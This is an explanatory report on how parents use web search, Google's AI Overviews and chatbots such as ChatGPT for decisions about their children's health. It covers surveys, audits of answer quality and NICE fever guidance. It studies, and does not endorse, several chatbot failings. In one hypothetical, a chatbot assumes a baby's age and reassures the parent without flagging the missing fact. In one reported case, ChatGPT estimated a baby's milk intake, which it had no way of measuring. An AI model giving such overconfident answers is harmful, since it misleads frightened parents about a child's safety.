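# How online search and AI chatbots shape parents' medical decisions for their children

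## What happens between a parent's question and a decision?

Parents make most of the medical decisions in a young child's life. They judge whether a fever needs a doctor, accept or refuse treatments, and choose whether to vaccinate. For more than two decades, many have turned to the web for help, usually through Google. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many have also asked chatbots, which answer questions in conversation using large language models (software trained on enormous amounts of text to produce new text). The two tools now overlap, because Google places AI-written summaries above many of its search results and most chatbots can search the web.

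The accuracy of an answer from online search or a chatbot is only one of the things that affect a parent's decision. The answer may change nothing because the parent had already decided. A correct answer may also lead to a bad decision if it doesn't apply to their child.

### Searching for someone else

When parents look up health information for a child, researchers call it proxy search, meaning a search on behalf of someone else. Kubb and Foran reviewed 33 studies of it in *Online Health Information Seeking by Parents for Their Children* (2020). They preferred "proxy" to the older term "surrogate" because a surrogate replaces someone who would normally do the job, and toddlers don't normally search for themselves. They also cite large studies suggesting that about half of all online health searches are about another person.

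Unlike an adult searching about their own headache, a parent searching for a child cannot feel the symptoms and must rely on what the child shows or says. Young babies cannot describe how they feel, which is why fever matters so much at that age, according to Benard Dreyer, a paediatrician quoted in *Fever in Newborns* on the American Academy of Pediatrics' website for parents. Even a temperature reading depends on the thermometer and where the parent put it.

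Parents make decisions whose consequences fall on a child who had no say. They are often frightened, and searching online can make the fear worse. Six of the studies in Kubb and Foran's review measured anxiety or distress caused by online information, and between 14% and 52% of parents reported it. In one of these studies, on parents of children with rare diseases, searching calmed 16% and frightened about twice as many.

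For these reasons, Kubb and Foran warn against assuming that findings about people who search for themselves also apply to parents. For example, among adults in general, women are more likely than men to search on behalf of others, but most studies that compared mothers and fathers found no such difference.

### From worry to action

The process starts with a worry, and parents can misjudge what to worry about. They may mistake a harmless rash for a dangerous one, or not realise that grunting with each breath is a warning sign.

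Next the parent puts the worry into words. Parents tend to type short phrases into a search box, leaving out facts such as the child's age, how long the problem has lasted, and what medicine the child has had. Some parents have already guessed a diagnosis and search for that, so everything they read is about the guess. Kubb and Foran list such lay diagnoses, and the wrong conclusions about treatment that follow from them, among the known problems of proxy search.

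The system then returns an answer, which may be false, out of date, or true only of other people. In an example of the last problem, the Guardian reported in January 2026 that Google's summaries gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without accounting for age, sex or ethnicity, so a reader could wrongly conclude that a result was healthy, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation*. Google removed the summaries for some of those queries.

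The parent then decides whether to believe the answer. Parents in Kubb and Foran's review mostly found online information easy to understand, but some had trouble telling trustworthy sites from others, and they did not always visit the sites they said they trusted. A clinician could help them check what they find. Many parents wanted their doctor to recommend good websites, but they rarely told the doctor what they had found, citing lack of time and fear of disapproval. The main concern in the rest of the literature is uncritical reliance, meaning that a parent acts on an answer without checking it against another source or with a clinician.

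Finally, the parent waits, treats the child at home, telephones someone or leaves for the hospital. This choice is a form of triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, which can delay treatment. The opposite error, over-triage, can leave the family in a waiting room overnight and take up a place in the hospital's queue.

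A later step can correct a mistake in an earlier one. A wrong answer does no harm if the parent rings a nurse anyway, and a vague question does little harm if the answer makes the distinction the question left out. Parents can also make a poor decision after getting an accurate answer.

### How a search engine builds its page

A search engine does much of its work before anyone asks a question. Google's *In-Depth Guide to How Google Search Works* describes three stages. In the first, crawling, automated programs follow links across the web and download the pages they find. In the second, indexing, Google's software analyses each page, groups pages with similar content, picks one to represent each group, and may store that page in a database called the index. The third, serving, begins when someone types a query. Software finds matching pages in the index and ranks them by estimated quality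 and relevance. It uses hundreds of factors, which can include the searcher's location, language and device, so parents in Dublin and Denver who type the same words may see different pages. Google does not accept payment for a higher rank, although it sells advertisements that appear alongside the results.

Google applies a stricter standard to "Your Money or Your Life" topics, where poor content could seriously damage someone's health, finances or safety. The definition appears in Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), the handbook for the people who grade samples of its results. It includes harm to others affected by the reader, so it covers parents searching on a child's behalf. In the handbook, "when to go to the emergency room" is a clear case, while how often to replace a toothbrush is only a possible one. The graders' scores do not move any page up or down; Google uses them to measure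 how well its search works and to supply examples for improving it. However, Google's algorithms give more weight to signs of expertise, authority and trustworthiness when they detect such a query, according to a Google white paper quoted in Search Engine Land's *How to improve E-A-T for YMYL pages*. That should favour hospitals and health agencies, though it cannot guarantee that the top page is right or that it fits the child.

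Two features can settle the question before the parent opens any page. One is the featured snippet, a passage copied from a web page and shown in a box near the top of the results. Google selects the passage for how well it answers the question. Its policy is that snippets on medical subjects should not contradict expert consensus, but this applies only to the box, so a page barred from it can still appear in the ordinary results below.

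An AI Overview is a summary of several web pages, written by Google's Gemini models and shown above the ordinary search results. *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that AI Overviews reach more than two billion people a month. They rely on retrieval, which means that the system fetches documents and bases its answer on them. Google tells website owners that its ordinary ranking systems pull relevant pages from its index, and the model then writes a response from those pages, with links. The model may also run several related searches, a technique Google calls "query fan-out". In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds also triggers searches for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. Because retrieval uses the ordinary ranking, a weak page that ranks well can end up in the summary.

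Google says in *AI features and your website* that AI Overviews often do not appear, because its systems show them only where they add something to the ordinary results. Questions about babies seem to be an exception. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found an Overview on 84% of the result pages collected for baby-care and pregnancy questions. Where a featured snippet also appeared, the two were inconsistent in a third of cases.

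Schwartz (2026), in *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries*, reported in August that some AI summaries now open to full length automatically, pushing the ordinary results further down the page. A parent holding a crying baby may never scroll that far.

### How a chatbot's reply differs

A search page, even one with a summary at the top, lists sources that may disagree. A chatbot gives one reply in an even tone, which is easier to read but removes some of the cues that help people judge information, such as who published a page and whether other pages give different advice.

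A chatbot can answer with or without retrieval. Without retrieval, the model relies on patterns learned from training data, which ends at some past date, and the answer doesn't come with a source page the parent could open. With retrieval, the model looks up documents first and can link to them, much as an AI Overview does. Many chatbots switch between the two depending on the question, and a parent may not notice which one the chatbot used.

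The largest difference between chatbots and search engines is that a parent can have a conversation with a chatbot. The parent can add a detail, object, or ask what a word means, and the chatbot can reply with a question. Earlier messages also shape later replies. A search engine normally treats "baby temperature 38.2" as a new query, whereas a chatbot that has just helped with a newborn's feeding schedule already has the baby's age in the conversation.

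A chatbot asked the same question twice can also give different wording, and sometimes different advice, because a language model builds its text piece by piece and usually chooses each piece partly at random. Search results change too, but two people looking at the same web page read the same sentences.

Search engines and chatbots are becoming harder to tell apart. Mehta (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal*, described summaries that responded to ordinary queries with friendly remarks, as if the searcher had started a conversation. Google also offers AI Mode, a conversational version of its search, and says that AI Mode and AI Overviews may use different models, so the same question can get a different answer from each.

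### A baby with a temperature of 38.2°C

Suppose a parent types "baby has temperature of 38.2" and leaves out the baby's age. The age decides most of what should happen next.

NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, sorts feverish children under five into red, amber and green groups by their risk of serious illness. A baby younger than three months with a temperature of 38°C or higher is in the red group on that fact alone. If a professional assessing a child by telephone finds a red feature but no immediate threat to life, the child should be examined in person within two hours. Between three and six months, a temperature raises concern by itself only if it is 39°C or higher. Past six months, NICE tells clinicians not to identify serious illness by the height of the temperature alone. They assess the child's colour, alertness, breathing and fluid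 intake, and a child with only green features can stay at home if the parents know when to seek help. NICE reviewed the guideline in April 2025 and left the section on risk unchanged.

American advice for the youngest babies is similar. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Infant Fever* recommends a medical evaluation, including urine and blood tests, for babies 8 to 60 days old who look well but have a temperature of at least 38°C.

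What a parent learns from a search page depends on how far they read. A good page on fever in babies will probably give the age limits, so a parent who opens it may learn that the baby's age matters. A parent who reads only the box at the top sees one passage, which might well be reassuring. NICE's *Fever in under 5s* (2019), a leaflet for the public, says that almost all children with a fever recover quickly and without problems. That is true, but it is the wrong thing for the parent of a five-week-old to read on its own. An AI Overview runs extra searches, known as fan-out, which could help if one of them covered when a baby's fever is an emergency and the model kept the age limits in its summary.

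If a parent's message leaves out the baby's age, a chatbot could respond in several ways. It could ask for the age, as a telephone nurse would. It could list the advice by age and leave the parent to find the part that applies. Or it could assume a typical baby, perhaps nine months old, and recommend fluids and rest. The last reply would read as smoothly as the others and give no sign that a fact was missing. The advice should reverse if the parent then says the baby is five weeks old, but a reassured parent has little reason to add anything, and people often leave out key facts when they consult chatbots. Conversely, advice meant for newborns could send a two-year-old to hospital unnecessarily.

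Even when a parent gives the child's age, other important information can be missing. NICE notes that some vaccinations can cause a fever in babies under three months, so a clinician would also want to know about any recent injection. One of the red signs is that the child appears ill to a healthcare professional, which neither a parent nor a chatbot can report.

Bad advice of this kind is also hard to notice afterwards. The EMSC Innovation and Improvement Center's *PECARN Study Reveals New Insights on Fever Management in Young Infants* (2025) describes nearly 5,000 feverish babies aged 61 to 90 days at 17 American children's hospitals. About 1 to 2% of them had invasive bacterial infections, which can be life-threatening. Most parents who followed bad advice to "wait and see" with a feverish baby this age would therefore never find out that it was wrong, and some would trust the same source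 more the next time.

### What different studies can show

Researchers need several kinds of evidence, partly because some harms are rare. Surveys can show how common a behaviour is and what parents remember of it. All 33 studies in Kubb and Foran's review were cross-sectional, with parents questioned at a single point in time. If worried parents search more, such studies cannot show whether worry leads to searching or searching leads to worry. Thirty of the 33 used clinical samples, mostly parents whose child was already a patient, so they include few parents who searched, felt reassured and stayed at home.

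In an audit, researchers send a system many preset questions and grade the answers. An audit does not measure whether anyone acts on those answers.

In an experiment, researchers randomly assign parents to see different answers, so a later difference between the groups can be attributed to the answer. But experiments usually sacrifice realism. Participants tend to judge a short written case with no sick child present, and they often report what they would do, not what they did. This gap matters a good deal for vaccines, because parents' intention to vaccinate can rise without more children being vaccinated.

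In a natural experiment, an outside event or an accident of geography exposes some people to something and not others, much as random assignment would. For example, fast internet might reach one district years before its neighbour, and researchers could compare hospital visits or vaccination records in the two. These records cover actual decisions about children, and there are enough of them to detect small effects. The comparison is valid only if the two districts would otherwise have changed in the same way, and the records seldom show what any particular parent read.

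## How many parents search or ask a chatbot, and about what?

Most parents who use the internet have searched for health information about their child, but estimates of the share vary widely. The 33 studies that Kubb and Foran reviewed had a total of 8,665 participants, and half of the studies had 209 or fewer. In the nine studies that asked about child health in general, between 52% and 98% of parents said they searched. Studies from 2017 onwards mostly reported figures between about 75% and 90%.

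Much of the variation in estimates of how many parents search comes from what surveys ask. At an Austrian outpatient clinic, 94% of 500 parents used the internet for child health information at least occasionally, but only 21% had looked up the problem that brought them in that day.

The samples may also overstate how much parents in general search. Education was the most consistent predictor of searching, and in several studies more than half of the parents had degrees. None of the studies had a representative sample. They recruited mostly from clinics, 29 of the 33 came from Western countries, and about 78% of the parents whose sex was recorded were mothers. However, the review stops in June 2018, and some studies found that parents with smartphones searched more, so searching may have become more common since.

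The share of parents who found searching distressing also varied between groups, from 14% of parents in Singapore whose children were having surgery to 52% of Italian parents of children with rare diseases.

Parents' habit of not telling the doctor about their searches, which eight of the studies recorded, may not have changed much. For *Health Care and Health Information Access by Parents With Young Children* (2025), McCosker, Beccaria and colleagues interviewed 11 mothers in regional Queensland, Australia. Some had asked their GP to recommend a website, but none mentioned discussing her own searches during an appointment.

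### What parents look up

People forget what they searched for, so a few researchers have examined the searches themselves. *Health‐related Google searches performed by parents of pediatric oncology patients* (Phillips, Hunt and colleagues, 2019) analyzed the Google histories of parents of children with cancer, from six months before the diagnosis until the parent joined the study, at least a month into treatment. About 13% of the parents' searches concerned health, compared with about 5% in the general population.

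Health searches increased in the months before the diagnosis and peaked about a month after it. Before the diagnosis, parents mostly looked up symptoms and practical matters such as directions to the hospital. Only 18% of the health searches were specifically about cancer, and in just over half of those, parents were looking for support, for example "cancer quote for son". A questionnaire about medical information could easily miss such searches. The logs don't depend on memory, but these parents had an unusually serious reason to search, and a query doesn't show what someone read or did next.

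Everyday searches are mostly about minor illness. For *Online Health Information Seeking for Self and Child*, researchers recorded 46 Austrian parents searching online, half about their own symptom and half about their child's. Cough was the most common topic in the child group, and 44 of the 46 parents used Google. First searches averaged almost four words in the child group, which leaves little room for details such as the child's age, and between two and three words in the other group. Forty parents began with a symptom and only two with the name of a disease, so parents seem to rarely start from a guessed diagnosis.

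In *Are Parents Getting it Right?*, a survey of 146 parents at a Toronto children's hospital in 2013, the most common topics were coughs and colds, skin problems and fever. 80% of parents started with a search engine, and only 16% had looked up a procedure connected with that day's visit. The Queensland mothers searched when a child was ill. They seldom looked for advice on keeping a child well, which one of them called common sense.

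Some parents spend a lot of time searching online about their child's health. In *Development of an Instrument to Assess Parents' Excessive Web-Based Searches*, parents of healthy children estimated that they searched for an average of about 37 minutes in a week when the child had symptoms, while parents of chronically ill children estimated about 62 minutes. The estimates varied widely between parents.

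### Searching before an emergency visit

Shroff, Hayes and colleagues (2017), in *Internet Usage by Parents Prior to Seeking Care at a Pediatric Emergency Department*, interviewed 262 parents at an American children's hospital in 2010 and 2011. Of these, 31 (12%) had searched online about the child's problem in the previous 24 hours, fewer than the fifth the researchers had expected. The share was 19% among parents whose child had private insurance and 29% (14 of 49) at a suburban branch of the hospital.

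Eleven of the 31 parents could not name any website they had used, which makes it hard to judge the quality of parents' sources from interviews. Nine said their reading had made them more certain that the child needed to come in, and six said it had made them less certain, though they came anyway. Twenty had been fairly or very certain before consulting anyone or anything.

Hospital interviews miss the parents who stayed at home, but questions about earlier occasions gave a hint of how many there might be. Among 20 parents who had also searched in connection with an emergency visit in the previous three months, nine said that online information had led them to avoid a visit, and four said it had led them to make one. This sample is very small. It also dates from a time when many parents still searched on a home computer, so the share of parents who search is probably higher today.

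### How many ask AI

The surveys of AI use are much more recent. Two of them report figures for parents, and both figures are above 80%.

In April 2026 Lurie Children's, a Chicago hospital, surveyed parents of children aged 17 or younger. According to its *AI and Parenting*, 81% had used AI for a parenting task, such as planning meals or finding a craft activity. Health or medical information was the most common use, at 53%. If that percentage refers to the parents who use AI, about 43% of all parents surveyed had asked it about health. The hospital does not say how it found its respondents or whether it weighted their answers to match the country's parents.

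The other high figure comes from the publisher of the Merck Manuals, a set of medical reference works, which has its own AI search tool and commissioned an online Harris Poll of adults. Merck Manuals' *Survey Shows More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools* (2026) found that 83% of parents of children under 18 had used AI tools for medical information, compared with 52% of other adults. Parents most often wanted to know about a particular disease (46%) or symptoms they were experiencing (41%), so many of these questions probably concerned their own health. Age probably explains a good part of the gap, since parents of young children are younger on average than other adults, and 77% of all adults up to the age of 45 in the same poll had used AI for medical information.

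Three other organisations surveyed adults in general and got much lower figures. KFF (2026), a health policy research non-profit, asked about the past year. When KFF (2026) polled a new sample in May, it asked how often people turned to AI for health information. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey that asked whether people ever used chatbots for any of eight health-related reasons. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports a survey by the polling company Gallup and West Health, a group of non-profits that works to lower healthcare costs.

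| Survey | Dates | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Health and Gallup | October to December 2025 | 5,660 adults | Used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice | 25% |
| Merck Manuals and Harris | February to March 2026 | 2,057 adults | Has used AI tools, including Siri and Google Assistant, for medical information | 62%; parents 83% |
| KFF | February to March 2026 | 1,343 adults | Used AI for physical or mental health advice in the past year | 32% |
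| Lurie Children's | April 2026 | 1,004 parents | Has used AI for any parenting task | 81% |
| KFF | May 2026 | 2,480 adults | Uses AI for health information at least monthly | 29% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues (Pew) | June 2026 | 3,488 adults | Ever uses chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |

### Why the figures differ

The Harris and KFF polls are the most useful pair to compare, because both finished on 2 March 2026 and Harris's figure is almost twice KFF's. Harris asked whether people had ever used AI for medical information, and KFF asked only about the past year. That should explain some of the 30-point gap, but probably not all of it. Pew also asked about "ever" and got 34%, close to KFF's figure for the past year, perhaps because most people who ask AI about health began recently. KFF's figure for monthly use rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% by May 2026.

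The definition of AI probably matters more. Harris named Siri and Google Assistant alongside ChatGPT, so a person who once asked a phone about a medicine could answer yes. Pew found that only 49% of American adults had ever used a chatbot (Guskin and Schreier, 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*), so it is hard to see how 62% could have used one for medical information. Among people who had recently used AI for health, 61% used general chatbots and 55% used AI built into web search, according to Gallup's own account of its survey, Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*. But someone who reads an AI Overview every week may not think of it as using AI, and would then answer no to most of these questions.

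How a poll recruits people also matters. KFF and Gallup start from randomly chosen addresses and telephone numbers. KFF interviews some people by telephone, and Gallup posts paper questionnaires to those without regular internet access. The Harris poll took place entirely online, where people who are comfortable with technology are easier to reach.

Even the same organisation can get different answers by changing the question. *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) draws on an October 2025 Pew survey that asked 5,111 adults how often they got health information from various sources. Only 22% said they got it from chatbots at least sometimes, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*. The 34% figure from June 2026 reflects eight more months of growth, but also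 a question that listed specific reasons for using chatbots, such as understanding lab results, which may have reminded people of things they had done.

KFF, Pew and Gallup did not publish separate figures for parents. The closest substitute is Pew's figure of 40% for adults aged 30 to 49, which is close to the 43% implied by the Lurie survey. About two in five is a reasonable estimate for American parents in mid-2026. However, Pew's respondents were often asking about themselves, so the share who have asked about a child could be lower.

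### Replacing the doctor, or filling in

Adults still turn to search engines for health advice more often than to AI. In KFF's February poll, 68% had used a search engine for health advice in the past year, more than twice the share who had used AI, and 80% had asked a health professional. Most people who use AI for health advice use it alongside medical care. In the West Health survey, 59% of recent users said they liked to do their own research before seeing a doctor, and 56% said they liked to do it afterwards.

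Fourteen percent of recent users said that AI advice had led them not to see a provider they would otherwise have seen. Gallup projects that this amounts to 14 million adults, but 14% of the 66 million users that West Health counts would be about nine million. The 14% figure relies on people's own accounts of what they would have done, and it doesn't show whether the skipped visits were necessary.

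People cite speed and convenience more often than cost or access. In the West Health survey, 71% of recent users wanted answers quickly and 42% wanted help outside normal hours, while 27% did not want to pay for a visit, 16% could not get to see a provider and 14% could not pay. Cost was a more common reason among poorer people. Inability to pay was a reason for 32% of users with household incomes under $24,000, compared with 2% of those with at least $180,000. KFF found a similar pattern, with 19% of all users and 32% of those earning under $40,000 naming the cost of a provider as a major reason.

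Lower-income adults are still less likely to use chatbots for health. Pew found that 28% of them did, compared with 48% of upper-income adults. So the typical user is fairly well off and wants a quick answer, but the users with the fewest alternatives are poor. None of these questions were about care for a child, which a family may be more willing to pay for.

In regional Queensland, long waits made it hard to see a GP. One mother described a two-week wait unless she rang every morning, and mothers used what they found online to judge how urgently they needed an appointment. Access to a GP may therefore affect how much difference an online answer makes, as well as how often parents look for one.

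### First-time mothers and ChatGPT

Surveys seldom record the questions parents actually ask. Savaş, Tümkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Primiparous Mothers Using ChatGPT for Breastfeeding and Infant Care*, interviewed 15 first-time mothers with babies aged two to six months, recruited at a university hospital in Istanbul. All had used ChatGPT for baby care, and most had degrees, so the interviews can show how mothers use it but not how common that use is.

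The mothers asked the chatbot about feeding, sleep, vomiting and reflux. One dictated each feed and nappy change and got a summary at the end of the day. Another sent a photograph of her baby's umbilical cord every day to ask whether it looked normal, which she said she could not have done with a search engine. Several wrote or spoke to the chatbot at night. They did not want to bother a doctor with small questions, and Türkiye has no organised system of home nursing they could ask instead. Some preferred the chatbot to relatives, who might judge them or give advice that was decades old.

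The mothers liked that ChatGPT gave one combined answer in a calm tone, compared with search. One said that search engines brought up many bad outcomes and made her anxious. A calm tone could help, given how many parents in Kubb and Foran's review found searching frightening, but it could also be a problem when there is reason to worry. The same mother's baby had lost weight, and the hospital had warned her that formula or intensive care might be necessary. She used ChatGPT to make a feeding schedule, and it encouraged her and estimated how much milk the baby was getting, which it had no way of measuring.

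Some of the mothers would not rely on ChatGPT for serious illness. One would ask it about sleep or feeding routines but would call the doctor about a fever, because she wanted advice specific to her baby. Another, whose baby had a severe allergy, hardly used it. She could also call a doctor at any hour, and said she would probably have relied on ChatGPT more without him.

This rule is sensible, but parents can follow it only if they can tell what is serious. One mother knew from the hospital that mucus in the stool mattered, but did not know what it looked like. She sent ChatGPT photographs to decide whether there was a problem to take to a doctor, and felt reassured by its replies.

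### How many check the answers

Half of the parents in the Lurie survey said they always double-checked AI parenting advice before following it, 41% said they sometimes did, and 9% said they never did. The question covered all parenting advice, so the 9% includes parents who didn't check advice on non-medical topics such as recipes. The parents who sometimes check are probably the more important group, because there are more than four times as many of them and nobody knows which answers they leave unchecked.

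Of the parents, 31% had followed AI advice over their own instincts, and 30% of that group, or about 9% of all the parents, had done so on a health matter. Whether this is worrying depends on what the instinct was. For example, a parent who wants to wait but takes a feverish newborn to hospital on a chatbot's advice has done the right thing.

In other surveys, the share of people who check AI answers depends on what counts as checking. In the Merck Manuals survey, 90% of people who used AI for medical information said they took steps to verify it, but only 41% talked to a health professional. Another 39% compared the answer with other online sources, which could include a second AI tool. KFF asked specifically about following up with a doctor or other provider, and 58% of those who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year said they later did so. Many of the rest may not have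 needed to.

In KFF's May poll, 69% of people who used AI for health at least monthly were confident that they could tell true health information from false in a chatbot's answers, compared with 51% of those who used it occasionally or never. Practice may have taught frequent users to spot errors, or people who are already confident may use AI more.

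## How good are search results on children's health?

Some parents don't check the health information they find online, and how much this matters depends on how often the information is wrong. Researchers were already measuring its accuracy in 2010, when a Google search returned a list of links and parents chose which to open.

### Ordinary results

That year Scullard and colleagues, in Britain, published a test of Google searches for advice on five children's health topics: the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism; breastfeeding by mothers with HIV; breastfeeding with mastitis (an inflamed breast); babies' sleeping position; and green vomit, which in a young baby can mean a blocked bowel. They compared the advice on the first 100 sites for each topic with British recommendations. NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors, reports that 39% of the sites were right, 11%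 were wrong and 49% did not answer the question.

Sites that answered were therefore right nearly 80% of the time, but this varied by topic. More than 94% were right on sleeping position, mastitis and green vomit, compared with 65% on MMR and autism and 51% on HIV and breastfeeding. These figures must exclude sites that gave no answer, since only 39% of all sites were right. Some of the HIV pages counted as wrong may have suited readers in other countries, because advice has differed between rich countries and places where dirty water makes formula dangerous. Every government site was right, compared with 55% of news sites and none of the sponsored sites, which had paid for a prominent position.

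Two years later Rachel Moon, a paediatrician, and colleagues did a similar study of safe infant sleep. They typed 13 phrases, such as "infant co-sleeping", into Google and checked the first 100 sites for each against the recommendations of the American Academy of Pediatrics. According to Scientific American's *Accuracy of Medical Information on the Internet*, 43.5% of the 1,300 sites agreed with the recommendations, 28.1% gave inaccurate information and 28.4% were irrelevant. Of the relevant sites, about 61% were accurate.

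Accuracy varied widely with the wording of the search. Searches for "infant cigarette smoking" returned accurate sites 82% of the time, compared with only 18% for "infant home monitors", perhaps because shops want to sell monitors. Product-review sites made up nearly a fifth of the results and were accurate just 8.5% of the time, compared with 80.9% for government sites. Educational sites were accurate only 50.2% of the time, possibly because some pages were out of date and some journal articles required a subscription.

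Both audits gave the hundredth result the same weight as the first. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that people read down to about the fifth. These older figures therefore describe what was on the web more than what parents were likely to read, and the top results were probably better than average.

Ordinary websites still had large gaps a decade later. *Interactivity, Quality, and Content of Websites Promoting Health Behaviors During Infancy* assessed 66 sites in 2021 and 2022, and only six covered their topics adequately. The average score was 53%, and the weakest subjects were expressed breast milk (33%) and preparing formula (43%). Advice on sleep was mostly correct, but this may not be progress since 2012, because the researchers excluded 42 online shops, and shops had done worst in the earlier audit.

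### How researchers audited the boxes at the top

Hu and colleagues ran the most detailed audit of how Google answers parents' questions above the links, covering both AI Overviews and featured snippets.

The researchers started with a public dataset of 10.4 million distinct queries typed into Bing. They kept those containing "baby", "babies", "pregnant" or "pregnancy", dropped any shorter than three words, and used a language model to remove queries about animals, celebrities and baby carrots. From the remaining 9,516, they took only those that open with a question word, then sampled up to 100 of each of six kinds ("when", "how to", yes/no and so on) for baby care and the same for pregnancy. This gave 1,037 questions, and rewriting 157 yes/no questions in three different tones added 471, for a total of 1,508.

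In April 2025 a program ran all of these queries through Google from a New York address, without logging in. An earlier test in five American cities found no significant differences by location. People graded the answers by hand, but did not sort the sources into categories by hand.

Overviews appeared on 84% of the pages and snippets on 33%. The 84% is probably too high for parents' searches in general, because many parents type a few words instead of a question. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got an Overview for 65% of questions, under 10% of other searches, and 27% of searches on health. Half of these trending searches were about sport, so they aren't typical either. Still, a parent who types "is my baby's rash dangerous" is more likely to get an Overview than one who types "baby rash".

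The results also depend on the mix of questions. About three-fifths of the questions, counting the rewritten ones, concerned pregnancy. About 44% were yes/no questions, mostly because all the rewritten ones were, and only 51 began with "why". The results are best read as describing how Google handles well-formed questions in this area.

### When the two boxes disagree

Google showed both an Overview and a snippet on 322 pages, and the graders judged whether the two were consistent. They called the answers inconsistent only if they clearly conflicted, not if one simply added detail. They sorted the conflicts into direct opposites ("safe" and "unsafe"), numbers that didn't match, and a mixed group that included different conditions, different levels of risk and answers to different questions.

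By this test, 32.3% of the pairs were inconsistent. This was about 104 pages, or 7% of all searches. Direct opposites made up 1.8% of the pairs, mismatched numbers 18.7%, and the mixed group 11.8%. When graders compared only the text that Google highlights, which may be all a hurried parent reads, 40.7% of pairs were inconsistent.

One pair of directly opposite answers was about whether feta is unsafe in pregnancy. The Overview's answer was that it "can be unsafe to eat during pregnancy", while the snippet listed feta among the safe foods. Both can be true, so the reader needs to know whether the feta was made from unpasteurised milk, which may carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause miscarriage.

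Baby acne lasts "a few weeks or months" according to the Overview and "a few days to a couple of weeks" according to the snippet. A parent whose baby still has spots after a month would be reassured by the Overview but might book an appointment after reading the snippet. Questions beginning with "when" had mismatched numbers most often, in 57% of pairs.

Not every pair in the count is a real conflict. On when babies can start cereal, the Overview gave around six months, and the snippet listed cereal among the foods a child can eat by seven or eight months, which is compatible with starting at six. The three graders agreed reasonably well (0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their definition of a conflict was broad, so it would overstate their finding to say that a third of answers contradict each other.

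The audit doesn't show how often an answer was medically wrong, because nobody compared the answers with clinical guidelines. Two boxes may agree and both be mistaken, and the grading doesn't identify the better one when they disagree. The audit also can't show whether anyone acted on the answers, though it's plausible that some people did. Hu and colleagues cite a survey by Giacometti and colleagues (2024) in which more than 80% of pregnant women said that online information had a medium to very high influence on their decisions, and 42% said they checked it with their doctors.

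### Advice to see a doctor

The graders also checked answers for "safeguards", meaning any suggestion to consult a health professional. They counted a safeguard as explicit if the answer called the consultation necessary or important, and implicit if the answer only offered it as an option. In Overviews, 9% of answers had an explicit safeguard and 2% had an implicit one. In snippets, 7% had a safeguard of either kind.

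These figures sound worse than they are, because some questions, such as how long baby acne lasts, may not need a safeguard. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which questions do. Overviews included explicit safeguards more often for the rewritten questions, most of which asked whether something was safe (13% to 21%, compared with 0% to 9% for the other questions). That difference is roughly in the right direction, but most answers about safety in pregnancy still didn't suggest asking a midwife or doctor. It would be more useful to know how many answers about possible emergencies lacked a safeguard, but the audit didn't separate those out.

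### Does a worried question get a worried answer?

A parent who already suspects that something is dangerous may search for its dangers. If the answers support whatever the question implies, searching will only strengthen the suspicion.

*Search Engines in an AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024), which examined tools such as Perplexity and Bing Chat, had already found this pattern in AI search engines, and so had *Generative AI Search Engines as Arbiters of Public Knowledge* (Li and Sinnamon, 2024). Hu and colleagues suspected that differences in topic might explain some of it, since people ask negative questions about things that really are harmful. So they changed the tone of questions while keeping the topic fixed. For example, they rewrote "Can infants have juice?" as "Is it safe for infants to have juice?" and "Is it unsafe for infants to have juice?"

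All three versions produced an Overview in 118 cases. The graders marked each of the 354 answers as positive, negative or neutral and found no statistically significant link between the tone of the question and the tone of the answer. The p-value was 0.08, though, close to the usual cutoff of 0.05, so a small effect is possible. Most of the questions were about pregnancy, where official advice is fairly settled. The study gives good reason to doubt that AI Overviews simply echo the searcher on such topics, but it provides little evidence about subjects where websites disagree more.

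Snippets, which are passages taken from a single page, appeared for 48% of the questions with a negative tone and 25% of the neutral ones, so an anxious searcher is more likely to see one.

### Where the answers come from

About two-thirds of the sources in Overviews and snippets were health sites, compared with half of the ordinary links. Among the most frequently used sites, social media and online shops accounted for 17% of the citations in Overviews, 9% of those in snippets and 35% of the ordinary links. Reddit alone supplied about one in eight of the ordinary results. By this measure, Overviews and snippets are a better starting point than a random link further down the page.

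Hu and colleagues found that 12% of snippets came from business and shopping sites, compared with 8% of ordinary results, and were concerned by the difference. However, the commercial web filter that sorted the sites had classified NHS Inform, Scotland's public health information service, as "business". That one site accounts for about a quarter of the snippets from business and shopping sites. Without it, the shares are about 9% and 7%, so the difference is not much to worry about.

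The most common source of snippets for these New York searches was the website of Britain's National Health Service. It's reliable, but countries differ in what they recommend and in what their shops sell, which may explain some of the mismatches between the boxes. A parent reading a two-sentence snippet may not notice which country it comes from.

### Wrong answers in the news and Google's response

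Google already hides some Overviews, which seems to filter out much of the worst content. Hu and colleagues found 157 that were in the code of the results page but invisible to the reader. Of these, 16% had little relevance to the question, compared with about 1% of the visible ones. The hidden Overviews also often contained anti-vaccination or anti-abortion material.

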